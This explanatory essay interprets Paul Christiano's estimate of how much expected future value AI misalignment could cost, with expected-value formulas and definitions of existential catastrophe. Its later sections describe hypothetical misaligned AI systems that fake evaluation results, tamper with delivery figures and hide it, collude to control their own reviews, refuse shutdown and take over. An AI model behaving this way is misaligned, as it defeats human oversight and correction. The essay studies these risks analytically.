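# How much of humanity's expected future could be lost if AI alignment fails

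## What does it mean to lose a share of humanity's expected future?

In a 2021 podcast interview, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI makes humanity's future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation (Filan 2021). Christiano, who had previously run OpenAI's language model alignment team, was then working at the Alignment Research Center on ways to keep future machine learning systems in line with human interests. His guess is easy to misread because "align" and "in expectation" have technical senses, and "the future" means everything that could ever happen to humanity and whatever descends from it, possibly over billions of years.

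### Alignment, takeover and existential catastrophe

Alignment here means what Christiano calls intent alignment. An AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what the people it works for want it to do, even if it does the job badly. Christiano's stock example of a misaligned system is one that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while people want human flourishing. The future is then some compromise between the two, and if the AI is far more competent than the people, that compromise may be nearly all paperclips.

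An alignment failure happens when people build and use powerful AI systems that are not trying to do what people want. It can lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values, or care much about them, come to govern the world. Neither term implies that anybody dies. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers human extinction and some futures in which people survive.

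One of the usual definitions comes from the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2013). In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he calls a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early, or could permanently ruin most of that life's chances of a good future. He describes four classes of existential risk: humanity could die out before reaching technological maturity (roughly, the most control over nature that is feasible); survive but never reach maturity; reach it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which he calls flawed realization; or reach it in good shape but later ruin its prospects.

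Flawed realization is probably the class that matters most for AI. One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, which, read literally, includes intelligent AI systems built on Earth. If such systems killed everyone and settled the galaxy, his definition would therefore not class the outcome as extinction. It would be a flawed realization if what they built contained only a small part of the possible value, and Bostrom is explicit that deciding this takes a value judgement.

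Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord uses "potential" to mean all the futures still open to humanity, including everything it could eventually achieve. Measuring the loss of a fraction of that potential requires a single quantity, and a simple choice is the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach. Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy humanity's potential, but Ord also counts a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out. In all three cases, Ord writes, humanity gets locked into a bad set of futures. Ord also says that he does not mean to exclude other animals, the environment or the successors of *Homo sapiens*, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

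In a footnote to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord suggests that a future that kept about a tenth of its value would be near the upper limit of what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano told Filan that he thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, and doesn't really use a sharp cutoff. This lets him count moderate losses on the same scale as total ones.

### What "in expectation" means

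The expected value of the future is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the future is worth 100 units if things go well and nothing if they go badly, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that they go badly, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 units. That is 20 per cent less than if things were certain to go well, although the actual future in this example would be worth either 100 units or nothing.

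An expected value of 80 can also come from a certain loss of a fifth of the value, or from a 40 per cent chance of losing half (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50). An expected loss of 20 per cent could therefore describe a likely, moderate failure or an unlikely, total one, and a reader who has only the number cannot tell which its author means. Filan asked Christiano a similar question, whether his figure assumed that alignment had definitely failed. In a separate interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano confirmed that by "10% worse" he meant a change in expected value, and added that he had made up the 10.

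Christiano also told Filan that humanity can't take many losses of 20 per cent before no potential remains. If each loss takes a fifth of what is left, three losses roughly halve the potential (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and ten leave about a tenth, though it never quite runs out.

Humanity's expected future shrinks when a good outcome becomes less likely or when the outcome itself gets worse, so an undramatic shortfall in quality can matter as much as a risk of catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that the future it then gets is only 10 per cent as good as the "best feasible future", defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Removing the risk of catastrophe would add a 20 per cent chance of a future worth 10 per cent, which is 2 per cent of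 the best feasible future (0.2 × 10). Raising the quality of the surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add the same amount (0.8 × 2.5). MacAskill offers these numbers as an illustration, though he says they are close to his own views. The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, and someone who expects surviving futures to reach 90 per cent of the best would find catastrophe the larger problem.

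### Why anyone counts the long run

The argument usually starts with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. It compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and the survivors' descendants could live throughout that time.

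*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) extended the thought to space and tried to quantify it. It considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, with roughly $10^{13}$ stars. On one estimate it cites, a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could draw $10^{42}$ computer operations a second from each star. A typical estimate for a human brain is $10^{17}$ or fewer, so the supercluster could run about $10^{38}$ simulated human minds at once, which Bostrom counts as $10^{38}$ lives per century. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, he gives a more cautious estimate of ten billion biological humans around an average star, or $10^{23}$ people in total. Bostrom cares more that these figures are huge than about their exact values.

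The waste in his title is the loss from delay, since every century in which nobody settles the supercluster forgoes that many lives. (Later writers mostly use the phrase for the loss from never expanding at all, according to a reference entry also called *Astronomical waste*.) He concludes that making technological development safer matters more than making it faster. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically influence lasts for years or decades, so the chance of getting there at all matters far more than the date of arrival. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 per cent of a billion.

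The argument applies even if humanity never leaves Earth. Bostrom (2013) calculates that a population of one billion, sustained on Earth for a billion years, would amount to $10^{16}$ lives of normal length. On that estimate, reducing the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Some critics doubt that the future will be nearly this large, or that anyone should act on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers.

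These sums also depend on ethical assumptions, which Bostrom sets out. He takes it that a typical life has positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. On a person-affecting view, which cares about people who exist now or are going to exist and sees no loss in people who never come into being, the answer changes a lot. Bostrom reckoned in 2003 that sudden extinction would then cost an average of 40 years for each of some six billion people. That is a vast disaster, but he put it in the same broad range as world poverty or disease. (The stakes go back up if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, a possibility he thought deserved at least a 1 per cent chance.)

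Some reasons to care about humanity's survival don't depend on how many people will live. In a 2019 talk, Ord mentioned what people owe to earlier generations, the imprudence of risking everything, and the possibility that Earth holds the only intelligent life in the universe. These may well be good reasons, but they don't define a quantity of which 15 per cent could be lost, so interpreting a figure like Christiano's also requires some way of measuring value.

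### A share of an unknown total

It may seem strange to put a percentage on the loss of something when estimates of its size run from $10^{16}$ lives to $10^{52}$. The reason it works is that the size cancels. Ord writes the total value of the future as

$$V = \bar{v}\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is how long humanity lasts and $\bar{v}$ is the average value of humanity at a moment within that time. Both are deeply uncertain. Now suppose that a catastrophe in the near term has probability $p$ and leaves nothing of value. The expected value of the future falls from $V$ to $(1-p)V$, and the share lost is

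$$\frac{V-(1-p)V}{V} = p$$

with no $\bar{v}$ or $\tau$ in it. If the catastrophe leaves a tenth of the value in place, the share is $0.9p$, so a 20 per cent risk costs 18 per cent. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. Ord points out that a permanent improvement of 1.25 per cent in every later moment would do the same.

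The cancellation works only if value can be at least roughly added up over time, and if the future at stake is about equally valuable whether or not the world came close to disaster. The second condition is doubtful. MacAskill, who credits the point to Trammell, argues that a world in need of saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or fragile, so its future is probably worth less than average even after someone saves it.

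A "share" of the future can also be measured against either the value the future would otherwise be expected to have or the value of the best feasible future. In MacAskill's example, a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe removes 20 per cent of the first but only 2 per cent of the second, because the futures that avoid catastrophe are expected to be worth only a tenth of the best one. Christiano's remarks could refer to either baseline, since "10% or 20% worse" sounds like a comparison with the expected future and "fraction of humanity's potential" sounds like a comparison with the best one. The two measures roughly agree only if one expects a future with aligned AI to be close to the best feasible one.

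### Deaths, takeover and lost value

People who ask how bad AI could be often don't say whether they are asking if humans will die, if AI systems will take over, or how much of the future's value will be lost. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Scenario | Do most humans die? | Does AI take over? | Loss of long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control and kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Nearly all, unless what the AI systems go on to build is worth something |
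| AI systems take the rest of the universe and leave people on Earth | No | Yes | Very large if the lives that space could hold count, perhaps small if only present people do |
| A nuclear war kills 99 per cent of people and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | Possibly small |
| A human dictatorship makes itself permanent | No | No | Possibly nearly all |

The war scenario comes from Parfit, and the dictatorship is what Ord called a "world in chains" in his talk. Filan raised the scenario in which people are confined to Earth when he asked Christiano what might follow a takeover.

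A forecast about one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance of human extinction from AI may still think a takeover quite likely, if they expect the AI systems to leave people alive. To turn a probability of takeover into an expected loss, a forecaster must also estimate how much of the future's value a takeover would destroy. If two forecasters both give takeover a 20 per cent chance, but one thinks a future under AI rule would be worthless and the other thinks it would keep half its value, their expected losses will be 20 and 10 per cent.

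## Does "10 to 20 per cent worse" assume that alignment has failed?

No, Christiano's figure already allows for the chance that alignment goes well. In the 2021 interview, Filan asked whether he meant the damage "if we definitely failed to align AI" or the damage averaged over both failure and success. Christiano said that the figure was unconditional. If someone told him that humanity was definitely going to "mess up alignment maximally", he would expect a drop close to 100 per cent, but not all the way, because he thinks the result would probably be a little better than a barren Earth.

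The 10 to 20 per cent figure is how much the risk of misalignment lowers the expected value of the future while nobody knows whether alignment will fail. If it does fail, the loss is close to 100 per cent, at least for the worst kind of failure. Anyone who mistakes the first figure for the second will wrongly conclude that Christiano expects misaligned AI to leave 80 to 90 per cent of the future's value intact.

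### From the chance of failure to the expected loss

Christiano didn't explain how he got from one figure to the other, but a short formula connects them. (The formula and the worked examples are illustrations. They aren't his, and the probabilities in them are invented unless a name goes with them.)

Let $S$ be the expected value of the future if alignment succeeds, $p$ the probability that it fails, and $r$ the retained share, meaning the fraction of $S$ that would remain after a failure. The future is worth $S$ with probability $1-p$ and $rS$ with probability $p$, so its expected value is

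$$E[V] = (1-p)\,S + p\,rS = S\,[1 - p(1-r)]$$

Compared with a world in which alignment is certain to succeed, the share lost is

$$L = p\,(1-r)$$

The expected loss is the probability $p$ that alignment fails times the loss if it fails. When $p$ is 1, the two losses are equal.

Suppose "close to 100 per cent" means a loss of 95 per cent. An expected loss of 10 per cent then implies a failure probability of 0.10/0.95, or about 11 per cent, and an expected loss of 20 per cent implies about 21 per cent. If a typical failure loses only half the value, the same expected losses imply failure probabilities of 20 and 40 per cent. Christiano's second answer describes a maximal failure, so it doesn't settle how bad he expects a typical one to be.

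Alignment can also fail by degrees. Some AI systems might want most of what people want and miss the rest, or people might align some systems and not others. The formula extends to such cases as a sum over degrees of failure:

$$L = \sum_i p_i\,(1-r_i)$$

Someone might see a 5 per cent chance of a severe failure that leaves 5 per cent of the future's value, a 10 per cent chance of a middling one that leaves half, and a 20 per cent chance of a mild one that leaves 90 per cent. These add 4.75, 5 and 2 percentage points to the expected loss, which comes to about 12 per cent, although the chance of some failure is 35 per cent. The average failure destroys about a third of the value, while the worst destroys nearly all of it. That person could give Filan the same two answers that Christiano gave.

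The sum does yield a lower bound. As long as no failure leaves a future worse than an empty one, each $1-r_i$ is at most 1, and the total chance of failure can't be smaller than the expected loss. On that assumption Christiano's guess commits him to at least a 10 to 20 per cent chance that alignment fails to some degree. It sets no upper limit, since a world certain to suffer a mild failure could have the same expected loss. (If some failures would be worse than emptiness, for example because AI systems created suffering on a huge scale, $r$ becomes negative and the bound no longer holds. A 10 per cent chance of a future half as bad as the aligned one is good would cost 15 per cent.)

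When the retained share is close to zero, $p$ and $L$ are nearly the same number, which is probably why people swap them so easily. Christiano has used "10 to 20 per cent" for both kinds of quantity. His 2021 figure is a share of value, but on the Bankless podcast he gave the same range as the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead (quoted by Al-Sibai in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*).

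The essay *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* lists Christiano's "10 - 20%" among various people's estimates of the risk, which range from 2 per cent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90 for Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It marks one entry, Holden Karnofsky's 50 per cent, as answering "a somewhat related question", a label that could apply to every entry in most such lists. In 2023 Christiano published a longer set of estimates, with separate numbers for takeover, for mass death and for an irreversibly damaged future. He said he did this largely because people had misinterpreted some numbers he quoted on a podcast.

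### Per cent of what?

The formula measures the loss against a future in which alignment succeeds. The same risk gives a smaller percentage when the loss is measured against humanity's potential. If humanity would achieve only half of its potential even with successful alignment, because other things go wrong as well, a 20 per cent chance of total loss reduces the expected value by 20 per cent, which is 10 per cent of potential. In general, the loss as a share of potential is $aL$, where $a$ is the fraction of potential that humanity would achieve if alignment succeeded.

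Christiano's remarks to Filan fit either denominator, but his 2019 wording points to the expected future. He told AI Impacts that the future is 10 per cent worse "than it would otherwise be in expectation", and he wanted to know what fraction of "our expected future" people lose by messing up alignment. In 2021, when he spoke of humanity's potential instead, he added that misalignment accounts for a minority of the total shortfall.

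We can use that last remark to estimate how much the ambiguity could matter for his own figure. Suppose he meant that misalignment removes 20 per cent of humanity's potential, and that by a minority he meant less than half of the shortfall. Then the total shortfall is more than 40 per cent, and humanity can expect to reach less than 60 per cent of its potential. Without the risk of misalignment, it could expect to reach less than 80 per cent. The 20 points are then more than a quarter of what humanity would otherwise get. By the same calculation, a loss of 10 points is more than 11 per cent, so the 2021 range would become at least 11 to 25 per cent of the expected future. That is a modest change for a guess this rough, but in MacAskill's more pessimistic illustration, the two denominators give numbers that differ by a factor of ten.

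Researchers defining existential catastrophe have also had to choose between these yardsticks. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define it as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They read Bostrom's older definition as comparing humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, which has the odd result that failing to get something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. They prefer to treat getting it as a separate kind of event, an "existential eucatastrophe", such as the origin of life, after which expected value is much higher than before. In the example above, where aligned AI brings half of humanity's potential, Bostrom's yardstick counts the missing half as a loss, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count it as a hope that might not come true.

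They chose expected value because "potential isn't binary". Their example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. The takeover destroys most of the expected value. If the chance of escape later disappears, most of the remaining value is lost too, so on their definition humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes. With a 1 in 10 chance of a full escape, for instance, the expected value would fall from 100 to 10 and then to zero.

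The example also applies to AI, and it affects what "the loss if alignment fails" should mean. On the day a company deploys a misaligned system, people may still notice the problem and switch the system off, so the retained share at that moment includes some chance of recovery. That chance is much smaller after a takeover. A forecaster who counts every misaligned deployment of a powerful system as a failure should therefore give a higher probability of failure, and a higher retained share, than one who counts only takeovers. The two forecasters may still agree about everything that will happen and arrive at the same expected loss.

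A percentage also needs a zero point. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, identifies the value of humanity's future with the amount that the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Because this is a difference between two outcomes, nobody has to decide what would count as zero value in some absolute sense. Christiano's comparison with a barren Earth puts the zero in roughly the same place. One of the definitions that Greaves considers then counts an event $C$ as an existential catastrophe if

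$$E[V] - E[V \mid C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V] - E[V \mid X]\bigr)$$

where $X$ is immediate and painless extinction, the vertical bar means "given that", and $\alpha$ is some large fraction. (Greaves suggests 90 per cent, but thinks 50 would also be reasonable.) The left side is how far expectations would fall if $C$ happened. The bracket on the right is everything there is to lose.

The baseline in this definition is what the person judging the event already expects, so it includes the risk of $C$. If that risk is moderate, including it hardly changes the size of the loss. With a 15 per cent chance of failure and a retained share of 5 per cent, the expected value of the future is about 86 per cent of the value of an aligned one. A failure would reduce that to 5 per cent, a drop of 94 per cent from current expectations and 95 per cent from the aligned future.

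### Failure where the most is at stake

The simple formula uses a single probability of failure and a single value for success. Both vary across possible futures, and the expected loss depends on whether failure is more likely in the futures where success would be worth more.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, an aligned future would be worth 10 units and alignment has a 30 per cent chance of failing. In the second, an aligned future would be worth 1 unit and the chance of failure is 5 per cent. Failure would leave nothing of value in either world. The overall probability of failure is the average of 30 and 5, or 17.5 per cent. But the expected value if alignment were certain is 5.5 units, and the risk of failure lowers this by 0.5 × 0.30 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 1 = 1.525 units, an expected loss of about 28 per cent.

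If the two failure chances trade places, so that the valuable world is the safer one, the plain probability is still 17.5 per cent and the expected loss falls to about 7. For total failures the general rule is

$$L = \bar{p} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,p)}{E[S]}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the plain probability of failure, and the covariance is positive when the worlds with more at stake are also the riskier ones.

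The sign of the covariance isn't obvious. AI capable enough to overpower humanity is probably also capable enough to help an aligned civilisation settle other galaxies, while a world where AI stalls at a modest level may have both less risk and a smaller future. That would raise the expected loss above the plain probability. But a world that coordinates well enough to align its AI might also use the future better, which would lower the expected loss. Christiano does think the risk differs between futures, and said in the 2019 interview that his 10 per cent would be higher if AI arrived soon.

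A similar problem affects the conditional figure. If people learned that alignment had failed, they would also learn something about the kind of world they live in, and part of the fall in their expectations would reflect that news. Greaves discusses this with an example called Secret lock-in, in which a dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows that the lock-in has happened. When the rest of humanity finds out, its expectations collapse, although the damage was done at the takeover.

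Conditioning, the usual way to revise probabilities, doesn't distinguish the discovery from the harm. It removes every possible world in which the event doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Greaves tentatively prefers counterfactual imaging, which takes each world where the event doesn't happen and moves its probability to the worlds that would result if the event did happen. Imaging on the discovery doesn't change the probability of a lock-in, because finding out about a lock-in doesn't cause one.

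The difference can be large for AI. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be careful or careless. An aligned future is worth 10 units if humanity is careful and 4 if it is careless, and a failure of alignment halves either amount. The chance of failure is 10 per cent if humanity is careful and 40 per cent if it is careless. The expected value of the future is then 6.35 units. Conditioning on failure raises the probability that humanity is careless to 80 per cent, so the expected value drops to 2.6 units, a fall of 59 per cent. Imaging keeps the odds between careful and careless even and makes alignment fail in both cases, which gives 3.5 units, a fall of 45 per cent. The 14-point gap arises because failure is evidence that humanity is careless, though it didn't cause the carelessness.

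In 2019, Christiano said that the future is worse "by virtue of" the failure to align AI, which suggests the causal version. His later answer to Filan started from being told that humanity definitely messes up, which sounds more like conditioning. If a maximal failure leaves almost nothing in any world, the two methods give almost the same answer, so the distinction matters mainly for forecasters who expect failures to be partial.

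### "If nobody tries to prevent it"

People also estimate how likely a disaster would be if nobody tried to avoid it. This condition concerns what people do and doesn't assume that alignment fails, since alignment could still turn out fine without that effort.

Christiano has given numbers for this case. In his 2023 estimates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns into diagrams, he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, including 15 points from AI systems built by humans. In the comments he guessed that the chance would be 50 per cent with no policy effort, then corrected himself and said that this figure was only for AI systems built by humans, so it should be compared with the 15. If people never made any effort, he thought an eventual takeover quite likely, perhaps 80 to 90 per cent, provided that nothing else went wrong first.

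Christiano also found it hard to say what "no policy effort whatsoever" would mean, or where voluntary measures end and government regulation begins, and he called this a serious ambiguity. A company that wants to sell a good product has its own reasons to make an AI system do what its customers want, and he thought it possible that this, with some modest concern from staff and managers, would be enough. The scenario he had in mind still involves quite a lot of effort. Developers also sell AI systems to police forces and armies, which use them to enforce existing laws and win wars, but nobody passes many new laws against AI. He doubted that a total and permanent absence of effort was a fully coherent idea.

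With a retained share of 5 per cent, and treating a takeover by human-built AI as the only kind of failure, his 2023 probabilities give an expected loss of about 14 per cent overall and 48 per cent if nobody tries to prevent it. The loss if the takeover happens is 95 per cent. One person could state all three figures sincerely in the same conversation. (The calculation also shows that his 15 per cent of 2023 is compatible with his 10 to 20 per cent of 2021, though he didn't derive either from the other. He asked readers to treat the 2023 numbers as having half a significant figure.)

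The commenter whom Christiano was answering had used another condition. He put the chance of disaster above 95 per cent if whatever people try turns out to be ineffective. That includes a world where strict laws and large research programmes still aren't enough, so it is a much more pessimistic assumption than people not trying, and an estimate close to 100 per cent is less surprising. Christiano still saw a real disagreement between his 50 per cent and the commenter's 95. He felt he had very little idea how serious the problem would be, and the arguments that takeover is a strong default hadn't persuaded him. He said that someone who was confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double Christiano's takeover probabilities.

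The commenter's estimate then depends almost entirely on whether the response is adequate. If the risk is 95 per cent with an inadequate response and close to zero with an adequate one, a 60 per cent chance of an adequate response gives an overall risk of about 38 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance gives about 76 per cent. Two people with the same views about the technology could therefore give these different estimates because they disagree about how likely governments are to respond adequately.

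Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, by contrast, already assume that humanity will take the risks more seriously as they grow. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all sources over the next century at about one in six. He thinks it would be roughly twice that under "business as usual", meaning that concern and spending stay at today's level. That scenario still includes some effort, since some people are already working on the risks.

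In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, the condition is narrower still. Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an extremely rough 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without any additional intervention from current longtermists (people who give priority to improving the long-run future). The condition removes only that small group's extra work, and Shah's optimism relied heavily on ordinary AI researchers correcting safety problems as they appeared. A commenter later pointed out that the interviewer had asked about something broader, the chance that "by default things go well".

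### Forecasters who are almost sure of failure

The gap between the loss if alignment fails and the expected loss is

$$(1-r) - p(1-r) = (1-p)(1-r)$$

and it shrinks to nothing as $p$ approaches 1. Someone with Christiano's uncertainty has to say which figure they mean. For someone like Yudkowsky, whom the list of estimates puts above 90 per cent, it makes much less difference, because nearly all of the possible futures they are averaging over are failures anyway.

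The table shows the gap for a retained share of 5 per cent. Its last column follows the definition from Greaves and gives the loss relative to what the forecaster expected before learning of the failure.

| Chance that alignment fails | Expected loss | Loss if it fails, against an aligned future | Loss if it fails, against prior expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 15% | 14% | 95% | 94% |
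| 50% | 48% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 86% | 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 94% | 95% | 16% |

At the bottom of the last column, failure removes only 16 per cent of what the forecaster was expecting, because someone who is 99 per cent sure of failure has already written off most of the future. If the definition is taken literally, this forecaster shouldn't call the failure an existential catastrophe. Greaves notices a version of this problem for catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, people's expectations would have adjusted by 2023, and supposing that the takeover happened would lower them no further. She suggests judging the event by the probabilities that held before it happened, but that works less well for a pessimist who expected the failure all along. Measuring the loss against an aligned future avoids the problem and lets optimists and pessimists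 agree on how bad a failure would be, even if they disagree about how likely it is.

Even the most pessimistic claims can be conditional. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that disaster is practically certain if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped). This doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build one. A reader who accepted the claim completely, but thought there was an even chance that governments would prevent such a system from ever existing, would put the expected loss from it at roughly half of the future's value.

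## Which failures count, and why might they be permanent?

Humanity would lose much of its long-run future to misaligned AI only if the harm spread across the world and people lost the ability to undo it. Most faulty products do limited harm because somebody notices the fault and withdraws them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a loss to follow quickly once anybody builds a superintelligence. Christiano usually describes a slower process that begins with AI systems that work well enough for people to keep using them.

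### Handing over the work

Christiano compares a misaligned AI system to a bad employee. A company can cope with one bad employee, but he asked Filan to imagine 10 billion people sharing the world with 100 billion such AI systems, which have roughly human ability and do virtually all the important thinking. In 2021 he guessed that only one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete.

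Companies might use many misaligned AI systems because the systems could still be useful. Christiano argues that an employee who cares only about performance reviews can be very productive, as long as the manager can usually tell good work from bad. In the same way, misaligned systems might spend years solving problems and making money for their owners, and a company that refused to use them would fall behind.

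People understand less and less of what is going on. Christiano compares them to someone who is very rich on paper but whose orders to subordinates never come to anything. This person can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

If people then decide that the delegation was a mistake, they have no other way to do the work as efficiently, and whoever gives up their AI systems falls behind those who don't. The AI systems may also refuse to stop. Christiano thinks that, unless people are very careful, AI systems will by then be running most of the militaries that matter. He doesn't expect people to resist very hard, so he doesn't think war is the usual result. If they did resist hard, he would expect violence or manipulation, with humans as a small minority that the AI systems could easily crush.

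An AI system doesn't need a survival instinct to persist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) attributes persistence to ordinary design choices and to institutional dependence, which can keep a process going even when no single copy of the AI runs continuously. A tax office that has dismissed its human assessors can't easily switch off the software that replaced them, whatever goal that software pursues.

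### A gradual loss with no misaligned system

AI systems could also push people aside while doing exactly what their owners asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because of voting and consumer choice but mainly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even autocrats have a reason to invest in schools and keep some popular support. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Widespread AI labour could put every government in that position.

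Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, and would count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell. It might look like an economic boom. People could live comfortably on investments or a universal basic income while nearly all economic activity served purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy.

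If governments taxed AI profits and shared them out, they would solve the income problem but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People who have lost their economic power would need their government's goodwill when it has less reason to give it.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for whole societies as well as for AI systems. They say a society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system in it follows the goals somebody set for it. Under Christiano's definition, this drift is not an alignment failure. His own gradual scenario could look much the same to a person living through it, but in his version the AI systems' goals conflict with those of the people they serve. A forecaster who includes the drift is therefore adding a risk that Christiano's 10 to 20 per cent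 doesn't cover and that aligning individual AI systems wouldn't remove.

Gradual loss of control is also hard to date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. A forecaster can estimate how bad it would be if it happened, but people might argue for decades about whether it had.

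### The sudden version

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). According to the book's description on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site, this is because sufficiently intelligent AI systems would develop goals that bring them into conflict with people, and people would have no real chance of winning.

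Christiano, who is sceptical of the fastest scenarios, explained to Filan how they are supposed to work. An AI laboratory's systems get good at AI research before they get good at running factories or flying drones. They improve their successors through many generations inside the laboratory, while the world outside looks much the same. By the time the resulting systems are deployed, they are so far ahead of people that they can take over very quickly. In this scenario, the same superiority makes the failure permanent, because the systems wouldn't allow people a second attempt.

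Christiano objects to the speed. Suppose human researchers double the productivity of AI about once a year. When AI systems match humans at AI research, they add roughly a second research team of the same size, so the next doubling still takes something like six months to a year. By then, AI would already have been one of the world's most important industries for a year or more, with plenty of visible applications. Christiano imagines this happening at a giant company that everyone is watching. He told Filan that he finds this scenario scary too.

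In the sudden version, people have to act before anybody builds the system. In the gradual one, they may get years of warnings, but they also have to keep responding for years. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, similarly argues that even mildly different takeover stories call for substantially different policy measures. It also says AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humans would go extinct.

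Another critic, writing in Lawfare, thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The two versions probably differ most on the last question. If weaker AI systems are already doing much of the world's research, they could be helping to solve alignment, as Christiano hopes, but they could also be the bad employees he worries about.

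### Would people notice and fix it?

Filan raised with Christiano the natural objection that AI systems won't go straight from harmless to world-ending, since there should be some moderately harmful ones in between that people can learn from.

Christiano agrees that there will be failures and that people will fix them, but he worries about the kind of fix they will use. Suppose a company evaluates an AI system every week, and one week the system gets a high score by faking its results. The company finds out a week later and changes the training to also penalize anything that looks bad within a month, which stops the problem. If longer frauds turn up, the company can lengthen the review period again. Each fix deals with every failure seen so far, so the only problems left are longer or more elaborate ones that nobody has experience with.

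He gave Filan an example from logistics. An AI system that runs warehouses alters the delivery figures that go back to its developers. The developers notice and add the episode to the training data as an example of bad behavior. The system might learn to leave the figures alone and deliver the goods on time, or it might learn that if it alters the figures, it must make sure nobody can ever record that it did so. Both lessons fit everything the developers have observed, and they won't find out which one the system learned until it has a chance to cut them off permanently.

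A single AI system would rarely have the chance to take permanent control of its own reviews. But people may end up checking AI systems mainly with other AI systems, all of which act to get good reviews. If these systems worked together, they could take that control. Christiano described this as a correlated and irreversible failure and said it's really unclear whether it can happen. He also thinks it might stay unclear until it is too late to do anything about it.

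He doesn't accept the strongest form of the argument, in which misaligned systems always hide their intentions and people never see any evidence. He suggests that some systems might settle for much smaller prizes, such as an island in the Caribbean. Researchers could learn a lot from a case like that, but the public might still dismiss it, because the developers would have fixed that particular system and a fraud over an island doesn't look much like the end of human control.

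Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe in them without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, the slide towards disempowerment could change course or reverse.

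Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider attempts at correction. They argue that such attempts, such as state redistribution, can backfire. They also argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on influencing politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But Jedlička is right that they treat the public as rather passive.

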